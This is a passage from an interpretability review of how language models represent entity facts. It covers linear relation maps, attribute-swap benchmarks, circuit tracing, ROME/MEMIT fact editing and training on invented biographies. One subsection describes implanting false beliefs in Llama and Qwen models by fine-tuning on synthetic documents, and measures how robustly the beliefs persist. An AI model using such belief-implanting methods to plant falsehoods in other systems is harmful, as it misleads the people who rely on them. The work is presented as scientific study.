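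Better controls can reduce these problems, but replacing a whole vector will still carry over everything the new vector contains. If researchers replace Paris's vector with Tokyo's and the model answers "Japan", "Japanese" and "Asia", an identifier, an entity record and a coherent entity state would each explain the result. To distinguish between these explanations, researchers have to change one attribute in Paris's vector and leave the others unchanged.

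## Evidence from reading out and swapping an entity's attributes

To change one attribute in the vector at "Paris", researchers need to know which part of the vector holds it. Some have worked backwards from the answer, describing how the later layers turn an entity's vector into an attribute. Others have searched for a piece of the vector they can swap with another city's without changing its other attributes.

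### One linear map for each relation

Many layers of attention and MLPs lie between the subject's vector s in a middle layer and the final vector o, from which the model produces its answer. For a fixed relation, all of this amounts to some function o = F(s), which could be very complicated. Hernandez, Wattenberg and colleagues (2023), in *Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer Language Models*, tested whether it is close to

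F(s) ≈ βWs + b

with the same matrix W and vector b for every subject.

They calculated W from the model's own derivatives instead of training it. For a prompt such as "Miles Davis plays the", the Jacobian of F is a matrix that shows how much each entry of o changes when an entry of s changes slightly. W is the average of the Jacobians for eight subjects, and b is the average of the remainders F(s) − Ws. The factor β, one number per model, corrects the map's tendency to underestimate how far o moves. *Linear Relational Decoding of Morphology in Language Models* (2025) notes that the method assumes only that F is differentiable. Researchers can therefore calculate such a map for any relation, and the test is whether it works for subjects that they didn't use to calculate it.

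Hernandez and colleagues ran this test on 47 relations, mainly in GPT-J, using only facts that the model recalled correctly. For 48% of the relations, the map gave the same answer as the model for most new subjects. The method worked much worse on the raw embeddings of the names, so it depends on enrichment.

Linear methods failed most clearly on the relation between a company and its CEO. GPT-J could name the CEOs of 69 companies, but no linear method the researchers tried matched the model's answers more than 6% of the time. The methods generally did worst on relations whose answers are names of people or companies. The researchers suggest that these relations may have too many possible answers for the model to encode linearly in a single layer.

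The researchers also ran the maps backwards to change the model's answers. To make Miles Davis a guitarist, they subtracted his final vector from that of Cat Stevens, who plays the guitar. They multiplied the difference by an approximate inverse of W and added the result to Davis's vector. For the relations they examined layer by layer, such edits changed the answer about as often as replacing the whole vector with the other person's. But an edit counted as successful if it changed the requested attribute, whatever happened to the others, so the edit to Davis might also have given him Stevens's birthplace.

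The maps can also recover attributes that the model doesn't output. The researchers wrote prompts that state a falsehood twice, for example that the capital city of England is Oslo, and then begin the sentence a third time. GPT-J's top answer was true for only 2% of nearly 12,000 such prompts. The map, applied to the vector at the last mention of the subject, ranked the true answer first for 54%. This suggests that the vector keeps information about the entity even when the model gives another answer. In the England example, however, "capital" comes before "England", so the model may have retrieved London only because the prompt mentions capitals.

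### A reader or another table?

One entity vector with a separate linear map for each relation closely resembles an entity record with functions that read its attributes, but a linear map can also be a lookup table. The simplest key-value memory, W = Σ vᵢkᵢᵀ, is linear, so its Jacobian is W itself, which contains every stored key-value pair.

The success of these maps shows that the last stage of recall is often linear, but the facts could still be in the later weights. For example, the vector at "Paris" might contain only an arbitrary identifier, while an attention head stores the country of every city in a weight matrix. Derivatives taken at eight cities would then recover the whole matrix, and the resulting map would give the right country for other cities too.

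Classifiers trained only on entity vectors and their labels avoid this problem, since they never use the model's later weights. If the vectors were arbitrary identifiers, learning that Lyon and Nice are French would not help a classifier place Paris. Huang and colleagues trained linear classifiers on the vectors at city names in layer 7 of Llama 2 7B. For cities absent from the training set, the classifiers identified the correct continent 96% of the time, the correct country 78% and the correct language 60%. Ravfogel and colleagues had similar success with probes for people and films. Spelling probably helps with some names, but these vectors contain more than arbitrary identifiers.

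Other attributes are much harder to read. The same kind of classifier found the award year of only 8% of unseen Nobel laureates and the birth year of 1%, although the model answered about 94% of the questions about laureates correctly. These results and the failure on CEOs suggest that the two accounts may apply to different kinds of fact. The vector may directly represent attributes that many entities share, such as country or continent, while the model may use it only as an identifier when looking up a birth year or a CEO.

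A linear map's failure to recover an attribute is weak evidence for a fact table. The vector could encode the attribute non-linearly, or a later layer could combine the subject and relation before retrieving the attribute.

### Swapping Europe for Asia

The swaps in *RAVEL* use an operation called the interchange intervention, where h is the vector at an entity's name:

h_new = h_Paris + P(h_Tokyo − h_Paris)

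The matrix P keeps only the differences along certain directions, ideally those that encode the target attribute. The Tokyo vector can come from a sentence that isn't a prompt for any attribute, such as "Tokyo is a large city".

Huang and colleagues score the result by averaging two measures. The Cause score is the share of tests in which the target attribute changes to the other entity's, and the Isolation score is the share in which the other attributes stay the same. An intervention that does nothing would score about 50 overall, since it would preserve every attribute and change none. A perfect swap of the whole entity would also score about 50.

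The table shows overall scores for Llama 2 7B, averaged over cities, Nobel laureates, verbs, physical objects and occupations.

| Method | Part of the vector that is swapped | New entities | New prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full vector | Everything | 40.5 | 39.5 |
| Principal components | Main directions of variation, selected by a classifier | 39.5 | 39.1 |
| Sparse autoencoder | Features learned without labels, selected by a classifier | 48.6 | 46.8 |
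| Linear probe | Directions from which a classifier reads the attribute | 48.8 | 50.9 |
| Mask | Single entries of the vector, trained to change the attribute | 52.2 | 49.8 |
| Multi-task mask | The same, also trained to preserve other attributes | 53.7 | 53.9 |
| Distributed alignment search (DAS) | Directions trained to change the attribute | 56.5 | 57.3 |
| Multi-task DAS (MDAS) | The same, also trained to preserve other attributes | 60.1 | 65.6 |

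Most of these methods do little better than leaving the vector unchanged. Even the full-vector swap scores below 50, so it often neither preserves the old entity nor fully replaces it with the new one. The researchers did not change the other tokens, which may still carry information about the original entity.

The scores for cities are higher. On unseen cities, MDAS changed the continent in 69% of tests and preserved the other attributes in 92%. For the country, the figures were 66% and 83%. DAS changed the country more often, in 84% of tests, but preserved the other attributes in only 30%.

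Apparently, researchers cannot reliably change Paris's country to Japan in a model while keeping its language as French. Country and language were one of two pairs of attributes that none of the supervised methods could separate, even with training to preserve the other attribute. The other pair was latitude and longitude, while language and continent were separable.

Results for Nobel laureates' birth years again differed. On unseen laureates, no method in the detailed results changed the birth year to the other laureate's in more than 2.3% of tests, whereas MDAS changed the laureate's field in 58%.

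### Later benchmarks and methods

*MIB* repeats the test for the country, continent and language of cities in two newer models. Half of its questions concern the swapped attribute and half concern another, so leaving the vector unchanged again scores about 50%. The continent was again much easier to isolate than the country or the language. At the best layer in Gemma 2 2B, DAS produced the expected answer in 85% of tests for the continent, 67% for the country and 70% for the language. In Llama 3.1 8B, the figures were 83%, 64% and 70%. Features from sparse autoencoders, which are trained to break a vector into interpretable parts, worked no better overall than the vector's individual entries.

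Sun, Huang and colleagues (2025) got cleaner swaps with a more flexible method, *HyperDAS*. They trained a second network that takes a description such as "the country of a city", chooses which tokens to intervene on and constructs the directions to swap. On Llama 3 8B, the method averaged 84.7 on *RAVEL*, compared with 76.0 for MDAS. For cities, it changed the target attribute in 71% of tests and preserved the others in 94%.

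The flexibility also makes the result harder to interpret. Sun and colleagues warn that a powerful method might insert new information into the model instead of finding what is already there. For three-token city names, their best version usually took the attribute from the last token of one name but inserted it at the second-to-last token of the other. If the method had found where the model stores a country, we would expect it to use the same position in both names.

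A symmetric version, which had to treat the two prompts alike, did as well on cities, changing the target in 77% of tests and preserving other attributes in 91%. Its overall average was only 76.9, mostly because it did much worse on verbs. The gain for cities therefore doesn't seem to depend on the odd choice of positions.

### What a clean swap implies

If a swap can change Paris's continent to Asia while its country remains France, then continent and country behave like independent fields. The high Isolation scores therefore favour an entity record over a coherent entity state, at least in the layers where researchers made the swaps.

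However, the training of MDAS, like *RAVEL*'s scoring, penalises the dependence between attributes that a coherent state would show, so MDAS may make attributes look less dependent than they are. DAS has no such penalty, so its swaps can copy Tokyo's other attributes along with the target. For most attributes, the best swaps used 512 or 2,048 of the vector's 4,096 dimensions, enough to carry over much besides the target, so DAS may make attributes look more dependent than they are.

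The attribute pairs that are hard to separate don't show coherence either. A city's latitude doesn't determine its longitude, yet those two attributes were just as hard to separate as country and language, which are related in the world. Huang and colleagues compare the unwanted changes to ripple effects, but a simpler explanation is that the model stores some attributes along overlapping directions, as a compressed record would.

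The swaps may also have been made too late in the model to reveal a coherent state. The detailed results for cities come from layer 16 of 32, and the model may already have derived the continent from the country by that layer.

Results from different layers are consistent with this possibility. When MDAS targets the country, it begins to work reasonably well on unseen cities at layer 8, where the Isolation score is about 50%. The score rises to about 80% by layer 16. The model may derive other attributes from the country between these layers, so that only an early change to the country would affect them. Or the vector at layer 8 may still mainly identify the city, and any swap large enough to change the country also brings in the other city's identity. A swap from Tokyo can't distinguish these explanations, because Tokyo's own attributes are the same ones the model would derive from its being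 in Japan.

### Dallas, Texas, Austin

Coherent answers can also come from a chain of separate lookups, such as Texas for Dallas and then Austin for Texas.

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) found such a chain in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a production model from Anthropic. The model completes the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". The researchers trained a set of 30 million features to stand in for the model's MLP neurons. Each feature is active on few inputs and often corresponds to a recognisable concept. Tracing the connections between active features suggested a path from Dallas to Texas, and from Texas together with "capital" to Austin.

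They then suppressed the Dallas features in the original model. This weakened the Texas features but had little effect on the features that promote capitals in general, and the model answered with the capital of another state. Suppressing the "capital" features left the Texas features largely unchanged.

In a more specific test, the researchers replaced Texas with California by suppressing the Texas features and activating the California features found with a similar prompt about Oakland. The model then answered "Sacramento". Other places worked too, but the features for places that aren't US states had to be activated more strongly. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that such places fit less naturally into the mechanism that this prompt activates.

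So the same later computation can find the capital of whichever place it receives, as a reader should. But the experiment tested only one reader. It doesn't show whether the California features would also have changed the model's answers about the state's governor or largest city. It also doesn't show whether those features contain "Sacramento" or only identify California.

The researchers also found a shortcut alongside the two-step path. The model might, for example, use an answer it memorised from a similar sentence. The researchers say their method gives satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they try, and that the published examples are successes. The Dallas case therefore shows that a model can pass through the intermediate entity, but not how often models do.

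### Two steps or one

Khandelwal and Pavlick studied this question in *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?* (2025), using 18 two-step tasks, most of them about facts or words. One task asks for the birth year of a film's director, and another asks for the Spanish translation of a word's antonym. Each prompt gives ten question-answer pairs without naming the intermediate step. For *Cape Fear*, the intermediate step is Martin Scorsese and the answer is 1942.

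The researchers looked for the intermediate result by applying the output matrix to the residual stream at each layer. They recorded the result's best reciprocal rank across layers, which is 1 if it is the most probable token at any layer. Of the examples Llama 3 3B answered correctly, 82% scored either below 0.1 or at least 0.5, so the model usually seemed either to pass clearly through the intermediate result or to skip it. Four other models showed a similar split.

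Whether the model uses an intermediate result or answers directly depends on the task. Nearly every antonym was visible before its translation, whereas a film's director was almost never visible before the director's birth year. Accuracy was only weakly related to whether the model used the intermediate result, so answering directly isn't simply a sign of failure.

The geometry of the embeddings predicted the difference better. In some tasks, adding one fixed vector to the input's embedding gives a vector close to the final answer's embedding. The better this worked for a task, the less often the intermediate result appeared, with r² = 0.65 across tasks. Where it works well, the model seems to treat "birth year of the director" as an attribute of the film itself. This resembles the first of the two one-pass designs that Ravfogel and colleagues analysed, which stores the result of the whole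 chain in the first entity's vector.

This test can miss an intermediate entity if the model represents it but isn't close to writing its name. Hochman and colleagues found that models can often recall facts from vectors that don't yet let them name the entity, and the same could be true of Scorsese. Khandelwal and Pavlick therefore also tried patching. They inserted the vector where the intermediate result was most visible into a prompt with the same first step but a different input and second step. For antonyms, the original answer's score fell by 0.95 on average, but the score of the answer that should have replaced it rose by only 0.20. Effects were smaller for questions about the headquarters or CEO of a product's manufacturer, though still larger when the company was visible than when it wasn't. The evidence that models use the intermediate result is therefore stronger for word tasks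 than for facts.

Models also often answer both steps correctly on their own and still fail to combine them. On four of the tasks, Llama 3 1B failed on 72% of the examples for which it could answer each step separately. The 405-billion-parameter version failed on 39%, no better than the 70-billion version. Writing out reasoning helped, since o4-mini failed on 18% of such examples, while GPT-4o, a model of the same generation that doesn't write out its reasoning, failed on 49%. If a model's representation of a park already contained everything that follows from the park's country, we would expect far fewer of these failures. A model that has to chain two lookups can fail whenever the intermediate entity isn't available where the next lookup needs it.

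### One swap, many questions

The most informative experiment would replace all or part of one entity's vector and then ask the model many questions about that entity. Researchers don't seem to have run it. The full-vector swaps in *RAVEL* and *MIB* come close, but the published scores are averages over many tests, so they don't show whether a swap that changed a city's country also changed its language, continent and currency.

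The study of cross-prompt reuse by Chen and colleagues also comes close to testing many readers of one fixed vector, but it instead transfers a change in the vectors from a run with a different question.

A good version would use a city whose language isn't its country's most common one. Montreal is in Canada, but its main language is French. Suppose that researchers insert parts of Montreal's vector into Tokyo's and ask for the country, language, continent and currency. Under idealised conditions, we would expect these answers:

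| Part of Tokyo's vector replaced | Fact table | Entity record | Coherent entity state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | Canada, French, North America, Canadian dollar | Canada, French, North America, Canadian dollar | Canada, French, North America, Canadian dollar |
| The country | No separate part to replace | Canada, Japanese, Asia, yen | Canada, probably English, North America, Canadian dollar |
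| The continent | No separate part to replace | Japan, Japanese, North America, yen | North America, with Japan no longer the country |

Replacing the whole vector would only show how many questions the model answers from it. Swapping only the country is more useful because of how the model then answers a question about language. If it still answers "Japanese", that would suggest the fields are independent, while "English" would suggest that the model derives the language from the country. "French" would mean that the swap had transferred Montreal's identity as well as its country, which a swap between Paris and Tokyo can't reveal.

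For the test to be fair, researchers would have to choose the directions using only questions about the country, without rewarding or penalising changes to other attributes. They would also have to keep the swap as small as possible and repeat it at every layer. If the model answered "English" only when the swap came early, that would be evidence of a shared cause during enrichment. Even then, the model might retrieve "English" for Canada in a later step, so researchers would also need to check whether the vector at "Tokyo" had changed from Japanese to English before the model processed any question.

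## Evidence from editing stored facts

Swapping part of the vector at "Paris" affects a single run. Researchers can also change the weights that produce the vector, so that the model gives the new answer in every later run. This tests whether they can write a fact the way the key-value account says the model stores it. Whether the model's answers about related facts also change gives some indication of how it connects those facts to the edited one.

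### Writing a fact into one matrix

Meng and colleagues built their editing method, ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), on the idea that the second weight matrix W of an MLP layer maps keys to values. To make a model place the Space Needle in Paris, they proceed in three steps:

1. They put the name "Space Needle" after 50 short random texts, record the layer's neuron activations at the name's last token, and average them. The result is the key, k*.
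2. They replace the layer's output at that token with a trial vector and adjust it until the model completes the prompt about the tower's location with "Paris". A penalty discourages changes to how the model continues "Space Needle is a", so that the vector still describes the same kind of thing. The result is the value, v*.
3. They change W so that it maps k* to v* while disturbing other keys as little as possible.

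The third step has an exact solution:

Ŵ = W + Λ(C⁻¹k*)ᵀ, with Λ = (v* − Wk*) / (k*ᵀC⁻¹k*)

The matrix C describes how keys vary across a sample of Wikipedia text. The added term is one column times one row, which is what "rank one" means. Multiplying Ŵ by k* gives exactly v*. For any other key k, the layer's output shifts by

(v* − Wk*) × (k*ᵀC⁻¹k) / (k*ᵀC⁻¹k*)

so the side effects depend on how much the two keys overlap. If C is the identity matrix, k* is (1, 0) and another landmark's key is (0.6, 0.8), that landmark receives 60% of the change meant for the Space Needle. In practice, C⁻¹ turns the update away from directions that many keys share.

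ROME's key does not include the relation, so the edit changes the layer's output at "Space Needle" regardless of which fact about the tower the prompt is about. The value v* must therefore change the tower's location without changing its height or architect. This means that ROME edits an entity record, so its success is not evidence for a fact table.

Meng and colleagues tested ROME on CounterFact, a dataset they built from 21,919 false statements to which models initially assign low probability. In GPT-2 XL, editing made the new answer more probable than the old one in 100% of 7,500 cases, and in 96.4% of cases when they reworded the prompt. For similar subjects that should keep the old answer, that answer was still more probable in 75.4% of cases, compared with 78.1% before editing. Ordinary fine-tuning of one layer made the new answer more probable about as often for the edited statement,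 but similar subjects kept the old answer in only 40.4% of cases. Dai and colleagues' method of editing knowledge neurons seldom changed the answer.

Some edits seemed to do more than replace a word in the generated text. After an edit changed Pierre Curie's field to medicine, GPT-2 XL wrote that he had collaborated with the physician Joseph Lister and invented the first vaccine, but it still described Robert Millikan as a physicist or astronomer.

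Meng and colleagues took these results as support for key-value storage for two reasons. An edit derived from the theory of associative memory held across different wordings and stayed specific to its subject. Edits also worked best at the subject's last token in the middle layers, roughly where causal tracing had found the largest effects.

The first reason is better, but it supports only the claim that an MLP layer can act as a memory keyed by the subject. Because the researchers optimise v* until the model gives the answer they want, the edit would probably succeed at any layer where changing the subject's vector can affect the output, including layers that never held the original fact.

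Later methods give firmer evidence about the keys. MEMIT spreads many edits over several layers. AlphaEdit also requires the update to leave the outputs for a large sample of existing keys unchanged. *SUIT* (Park, Kim and Jo, 2025) splits each key into a part that varies between entities and a part that most entities share. On prompts about similar subjects, 68% of the disturbance from MEMIT and 81% of that from AlphaEdit came through the shared part. SUIT removes the shared part and confines the change in value to two directions. After 1,000 edits to an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, the model retained 74% of known facts about similar subjects with SUIT, compared with 31% with AlphaEdit and 28% with MEMIT. The arithmetic of associative memory predicts this interference between overlapping keys.

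### Why tracing doesn't find the best layer to edit

The second reason, the match between tracing and editing, rested on averages over many facts. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, checked whether the match held for individual facts. For 652 facts that GPT-J recalled correctly, they compared the tracing effect of the MLP outputs around a layer with how well ROME worked at that layer. They scored each edit by how much it raised the new answer's probability, as a share of the largest possible increase.

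If edits worked by overwriting a fact where the model stores it, edit success should rise with the strength of the tracing results. At layer 6, the usual choice for GPT-J, the correlation between the two was −0.13, and in most other layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in edit success, and adding the tracing results raised this to 94.8%.

These percentages exaggerate the contrast somewhat. ROME scored above 96% on average at every layer that Hase and colleagues tested except the last, so there was little variation for tracing to explain. Edits to the last layer probably fail because no attention layer follows it, so a change at the subject's token can't reach the end of the prompt. But the result also held for reworded prompts, for side effects on similar subjects, for other editing methods and for GPT-2 XL, so ROME's uniformly high scores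 can't be the whole explanation.

Hase and colleagues also tried tasks closer to tracing, such as erasing a fact or strengthening it. Tracing results best predicted editing success when they trained the model to answer correctly with the subject obscured by noise, as in tracing. Even then, tracing explained only about 3% more of the variation in editing success than the choice of layer did.

Their explanation is that one layer's edit can override information that other layers have added. Many layers could store a given fact, and training happens to use some of them. They acknowledge a difficulty with this idea: rearranging a transformer's layers badly damages it, so the layer at which information arrives ought to matter. Kowshik and Feucht conclude more broadly that a fact involves many layers and parameters. The redundant paths that Hochman and colleagues found also suggest this.

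*The Anatomy of an Edit* (Cao, Wang and Schütze, 2026) examines how an edited model arrives at its new answer. The study calculated how much each layer's attention and MLP components contributed to the old and new answers, before and after successful edits to GPT-2 XL and Llama 2 7B. Most of the new answer's gain came from attention in the middle and late layers. In GPT-2 XL, the MLP layers added little to this gain directly, although ROME and MEMIT change only MLP weights.

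This pattern fits the three-step outline of recall, with later attention heads passing on what the edited MLP wrote. An edit could then work at many layers, as long as enough heads read the vector afterwards. The attribution method only divides up the output, so it doesn't establish this route by intervention. The route could still plausibly explain why tracing and editing disagree, without implying that either result is wrong.

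### One edit and its consequences

A rewritten answer and its paraphrases can't distinguish an isolated change from a coherent one. Cohen and colleagues created RippleEdits in 2023 to test the surrounding facts. Liu, Durrett and Choi (2025), in *PropMEND*, summarise its six criteria and use the election of Keir Starmer as an example of new knowledge. Suppose an edit changes the prime minister of the United Kingdom from Rishi Sunak to Starmer. Five of the criteria then lead to questions like these:

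| Criterion | Question | Expected answer |
|---|---|---|
| Subject aliasing | Who is the prime minister of Britain? | Keir Starmer |
| Logical generalisation | Which office does Keir Starmer hold? | Prime minister of the United Kingdom |
| Compositionality I | In which year was the prime minister of the United Kingdom born? | 1962 |
| Compositionality II | Who is the prime minister of the country that Manchester is in? | Keir Starmer |
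| Relation specificity | What is the capital of the United Kingdom? | London, as before |

The sixth, forgetfulness, applies to relations with several answers. If an edit gives someone a new sibling, the model should still name the existing ones.

Only some of these questions help show whether a model has a coherent entity state. The first composition question, for instance, can be answered with two separate lookups. Logical generalisation comes closest to testing whether one entity's attributes depend on each other, for example when changing a person's mother implies that their siblings change too.

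Cao and colleagues tested 120 edits from the part of RippleEdits that covers well-known entities, and used 73 of them for each composition score. The table gives the share of correct answers. IKE puts the new fact and some examples into the prompt instead of changing weights. MEGA, Cao and colleagues' own method, changes activations in the middle and late layers.

| Model and method | Edited fact | Composition I | Composition II | Same subject, other relations |
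|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL, ROME | 96% | 22% | 0% | 27% |
| GPT-2 XL, MEMIT | 55% | 24% | 0% | 38% |
| GPT-2 XL, IKE | 96% | 9% | 0% | 39% |
| GPT-2 XL, MEGA | 80% | 28% | 45% | 32% |
| Llama 2 7B, ROME | 99% | 20% | 4% | 53% |
| Llama 2 7B, MEMIT | 98% | 18% | 3% | 41% |
| Llama 2 7B, IKE | 93% | 6% | 0% | 86% |
| Llama 2 7B, MEGA | 82% | 7% | 25% | 33% |

ROME's key helps explain the gap between the two kinds of composition. The question about the prime minister's birth year contains the words "United Kingdom", so it activates the edited key. The question about Manchester doesn't contain those words. The model may work out internally that Manchester is in the United Kingdom, but nothing ensures that this produces the same neuron activity, at the same layer, as reading the country's name. We would therefore expect a score near zero because of how ROME writes a fact, however the model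 stored the old fact.

MEGA's higher scores on the second kind are consistent with this, since it uses a separate detector, not the edited name, to select which prompts the edit should affect. The detector may account for much of MEGA's success, so that success doesn't show that the model has a shared state either.

IKE's scores of zero are a reason to interpret all the composition scores cautiously. If a model fails even with the new fact in its prompt, the cause may be the difficulty of the question or the format of the test. IKE also scored only 1–5% on alternative names for the subject, which should be easy, so this setup may have handled prompts badly.

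### Does the model know the rest of the answer?

Liu and colleagues studied this problem in a Llama 3.2 model with 1 billion parameters, using 500 edits. Of the 2,959 questions whose answers should reflect the edit, 1,373 had answers that appeared word for word in the edited sentence. A model can answer those by repeating part of that sentence, so Liu and colleagues scored the rest separately.

On the remaining questions, the unedited model scored 9.2%. Training all its weights further on the new sentence raised accuracy on the repeated answers from 11.6% to 76.0%, but accuracy on the remaining questions was 7.8%. MEMIT reached 12.7% on them. Putting the new fact in the prompt gave 22.4%, the best result among the existing approaches.

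The prompt result suggests that edits fail to use some of the model's ability to draw inferences. But edits can't be expected to score high on these questions, since the model still missed more than three quarters of them when the new fact was in the prompt. Many of the questions are about obscure people. A model that has never learned who Starmer's siblings are can't name them, however an edit changes its representation of the United Kingdom.

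Liu and colleagues then trained a second network, PropMEND, to convert the ordinary training update for a new fact into one that also lets the model answer related questions. PropMEND matched the 22.4% without needing the fact in the prompt, so some weight changes improve answers to related questions more than ROME's or MEMIT's do. On a new dataset that used only well-known countries, people and other entities for the second step, PropMEND answered 64.0% of questions when its training had covered the entities and relations, but 17.7% when it had covered neither. We would expect better transfer if it had learned a general way to write into a state that every reader uses. It may have partly learned to prepare answers for particular kinds of follow-up question.

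Newer RippleEdits scores are much higher, but they measure something different. *Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) applied 839 edits to three models. In Llama 3 8B, logical generalisation ranged from 54% for ROME to 72% for the paper's own method. However, the researchers gave every method a set of related facts to change along with the main one. A fact table could score well under these conditions, because the researchers had already worked out many of the consequences and included them in the edits.

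Their analysis of GPT-J is more useful for the two accounts. With most editing methods, related facts were more likely to change as intended if pretraining had already tied them to the edited fact, meaning that the same parameter changes affected both. Facts that should have stayed the same were disrupted most when their keys lay close together. Both patterns are correlations, but they suggest that an edit's effects on other facts follow overlaps in the weights, which may or may not match the edit's logical consequences.

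### Teaching a false fact with thousands of documents

Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, asked more of an edited model than related answers. They implanted 24 false facts, one at a time, in Llama 3.3 70B. The facts ranged from plausible recent events, through subtle errors such as Roman concrete healing itself by absorbing methane, to the claim that gravity follows an inverse cube law. The researchers measured what they call belief depth in three ways:

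- **Generality:** whether the model applies the fact in related tasks. A model taught that cakes bake at 450°F, not 350°F, might have to write code for a smart oven or estimate a bakery's maintenance budget.
- **Robustness:** whether the model keeps to the fact after a warning that its training contained something false, or during a debate with another model.
- **Internal representation:** whether linear probes trained to separate true statements from false ones classify the new fact as true.

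AlphaEdit did badly on the behavioural tests, often implanting one aspect or consequence of a fact without making the model's other answers agree with it. This is some evidence against a shared state that AlphaEdit could update, but the method was also poorly suited to the task. Each false fact came with a description several paragraphs long, which Slocum and colleagues had to split into one-sentence replacements. Making many such replacements one by one is a poor test of whether a single change would have spread.

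Training on synthetic documents worked much better. The researchers had a language model write articles, textbook passages and other texts that treated the false fact as true. They fine-tuned Llama on 40,000 of these, mixed with 40,000 ordinary web pages. For most facts, the models used the false information in indirect tasks and kept giving it when challenged. In another model, Qwen3 32B, longer reasoning had almost no effect on six implanted facts.

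This success is hard to interpret because the documents are generated from a description that includes supporting background and likely implications as well as the fact itself. A model trained on thousands of varied texts about hot ovens may memorise separate facts about recipes, equipment and kitchen safety. Its answers would then be consistent because its training texts were, even though no single state had changed.

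Slocum and colleagues also found that varied documents produced wider generalisation than paraphrases of the same description. Variety may teach more of the implications directly, or it may prevent the model from tying the fact to particular wording, which would be compatible with a shared representation. Some effects reached quite far. For example, the altered law of gravity changed a model's estimate of the chance of finding exoplanets. This would be stronger evidence if the researchers had kept everything about planets out of the documents.

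Models used the least plausible facts least consistently. The model that was taught the inverse cube law used it to solve physics problems, but could identify it as false when asked to criticise a text that stated it. The model seems to have kept the correct law too, and used one or the other depending on the request.

Ordinary truth probes classified most facts implanted with synthetic documents as true and the facts they replaced as false. For a stricter test, the researchers implanted 20 false and 20 true facts in Llama 3.1 8B and trained probes to find any direction that separated false from true. These probes still identified most of the false facts, but missed all those about events after the model's original training data ended and three of the five about earlier events. This shows that the model represents the missed facts much as it represents true ones, but the test doesn't measure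 whether the attributes of an entity changed together.

### When one edit damages many entities

With natural facts, nobody knows which consequences the original model would have drawn. Nishi, Ramesh and colleagues (2025), in *Representation Shattering in Transformers*, avoided this uncertainty with a small artificial world. They arranged the same 2,048 entities in three rings, the second and third in different random orders. Each ring had eight relations, one for each position up to four places away in either direction. A two-layer transformer learned these facts from random walks around the rings.

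The facts within a ring constrain one another. If B is one place clockwise from A, then A is one place anticlockwise from B. The researchers left some relations out of the directly stated facts, and the trained model still got 94–99% of the omitted relations right. After the model had processed a relation, its vectors for the entities also formed a ring. This model had therefore learned a structure from which it could derive facts it had never seen stated.

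Nishi and colleagues then used ROME to change one fact at a time. When the new answer was one place away from the old one, accuracy on the other facts fell by about 2 percentage points. At two places it fell by about 67 points, and at three or four by about 75. The ring became more distorted as the distance grew. Even edits that corrected one of the model's mistakes lowered accuracy by about 22 points on average. Across these corrections, the distortion of the vectors accounted for about 90% of the variation in how much accuracy fell.

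The researchers call this representation shattering. They found a similar pattern in Llama 3 8B, whose vectors for the months also form a ring. Making 36 MEMIT edits that gave wrong answers to questions about the order of months distorted the ring and lowered the model's score on a general reasoning test. Both effects increased with the size of the errors. These edits were harsher than the single edits in the small model because they repeatedly contradicted facts about the same 12 months.

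The small model had the kind of interdependence that a coherent state requires, but editing it with ROME still didn't produce a coherent change. Incoherent answers after an edit therefore don't show that the original model stored its facts separately.

However, changing one neighbour in a ring while leaving the rest in place describes an impossible arrangement, so the model had no complete set of right answers to reach. The damage is therefore not a failed ripple in the usual sense. Accuracy also fell by about as much in the two rings unrelated to the edit. Nishi and colleagues attribute such losses to facts that share parameters. They measured the ring after the model had read a relation, so it may not be present in the entity's vector before the model reads any question.

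### Separate facts or a bypassed state

Failed ripples have two main explanations. The model may store the facts separately, so that changing one would not change the others. Or the facts may depend on a shared state that the edit bypasses, for instance because v* pushes the model towards saying "Japan" without changing the model's usual representation of which country Paris is in. The one-way edit to Canada's capital that Niu and colleagues reported fits either explanation.

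Existing scores don't strongly favour either account. ROME's key readily explains its near-zero results on the second kind of composition, and many other failures reflect facts the model hadn't learned. The attribute swaps in *RAVEL* are better, though still qualified, evidence that some attributes are separate. The artificial rings show that structured entity state is possible, at least in a small model.

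To distinguish the two accounts, researchers could edit the country of Paris in one layer's weights and, in a second experiment, swap only the country in the vector that leaves that layer. They would then ask both models for Paris's continent and currency. If the swap changed those answers and the edit didn't, the edit must have missed something that the model uses. If neither changed them at any layer, it would be more likely that the model stores these facts separately.

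Researchers could also restrict v* to the directions that normally carry an entity's country. SUIT already shows that two directions per fact are enough to change an answer, but it finds them by optimising for that answer. If an edit along the model's own country directions also changed the continent, and an equally successful ROME edit didn't, that would be strong evidence of a bypass, provided that the change in continent was already visible in the vector at "Paris" and didn't come from a later lookup.

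The corresponding test for synthetic documents is to leave out one consequence of the edited fact. The documents could describe Paris as a Japanese city in many ways without ever mentioning money or prices. If the vector at "Paris" still switched from encoding the euro to encoding the yen before the model read any question, repetition of the answer in training couldn't explain the change.

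## Evidence from teaching models new facts and new entities

Editing replaces a fact that a model already has, so the old answer may remain in the weights. Researchers can avoid this by training a model on people or places that are new to it, then asking questions that the training examples didn't cover. The number of examples needed for a new entity should depend on whether the model uses a fact table, an entity record or a coherent entity state.

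### Biographies that a model can recite but not use

Two results from 2023 shaped most of the later work. In one, Allen-Zhu and Li (2023), in *Physics of Language Models*, invented 100,000 people, each with a birth date, birth city, university, major, employer and place of work. They trained small transformers from scratch on these people's biographies, fine-tuned them on questions about half of the people, and tested them on questions about the other half. The training data included the second half's biographies but no questions about those people.

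When each person had only one biography, with the six facts always in the same order, the models memorised the text almost perfectly but answered only 9.7% of the test questions correctly. They did best on birth dates (33%), which came directly after the name. Larger models and longer training didn't solve the problem. With five biographies per person, differing in wording and in the order of the facts, accuracy rose to 96.6%.

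To find out why, Allen-Zhu and Li trained nearly linear probes on the last layer's vectors at different points in a biography. In models that had seen one biography per person, a probe for the employer was right only about 2% of the time until the word just before the employer's name, when it became almost always right. These models had apparently learned to predict the employer from all of the preceding text, for example by associating a job at Meta with being born on 2 October 1996 and studying at MIT. In models trained on five varied biographies per person, probes could read all six attributes almost perfectly before the text had mentioned any of them.

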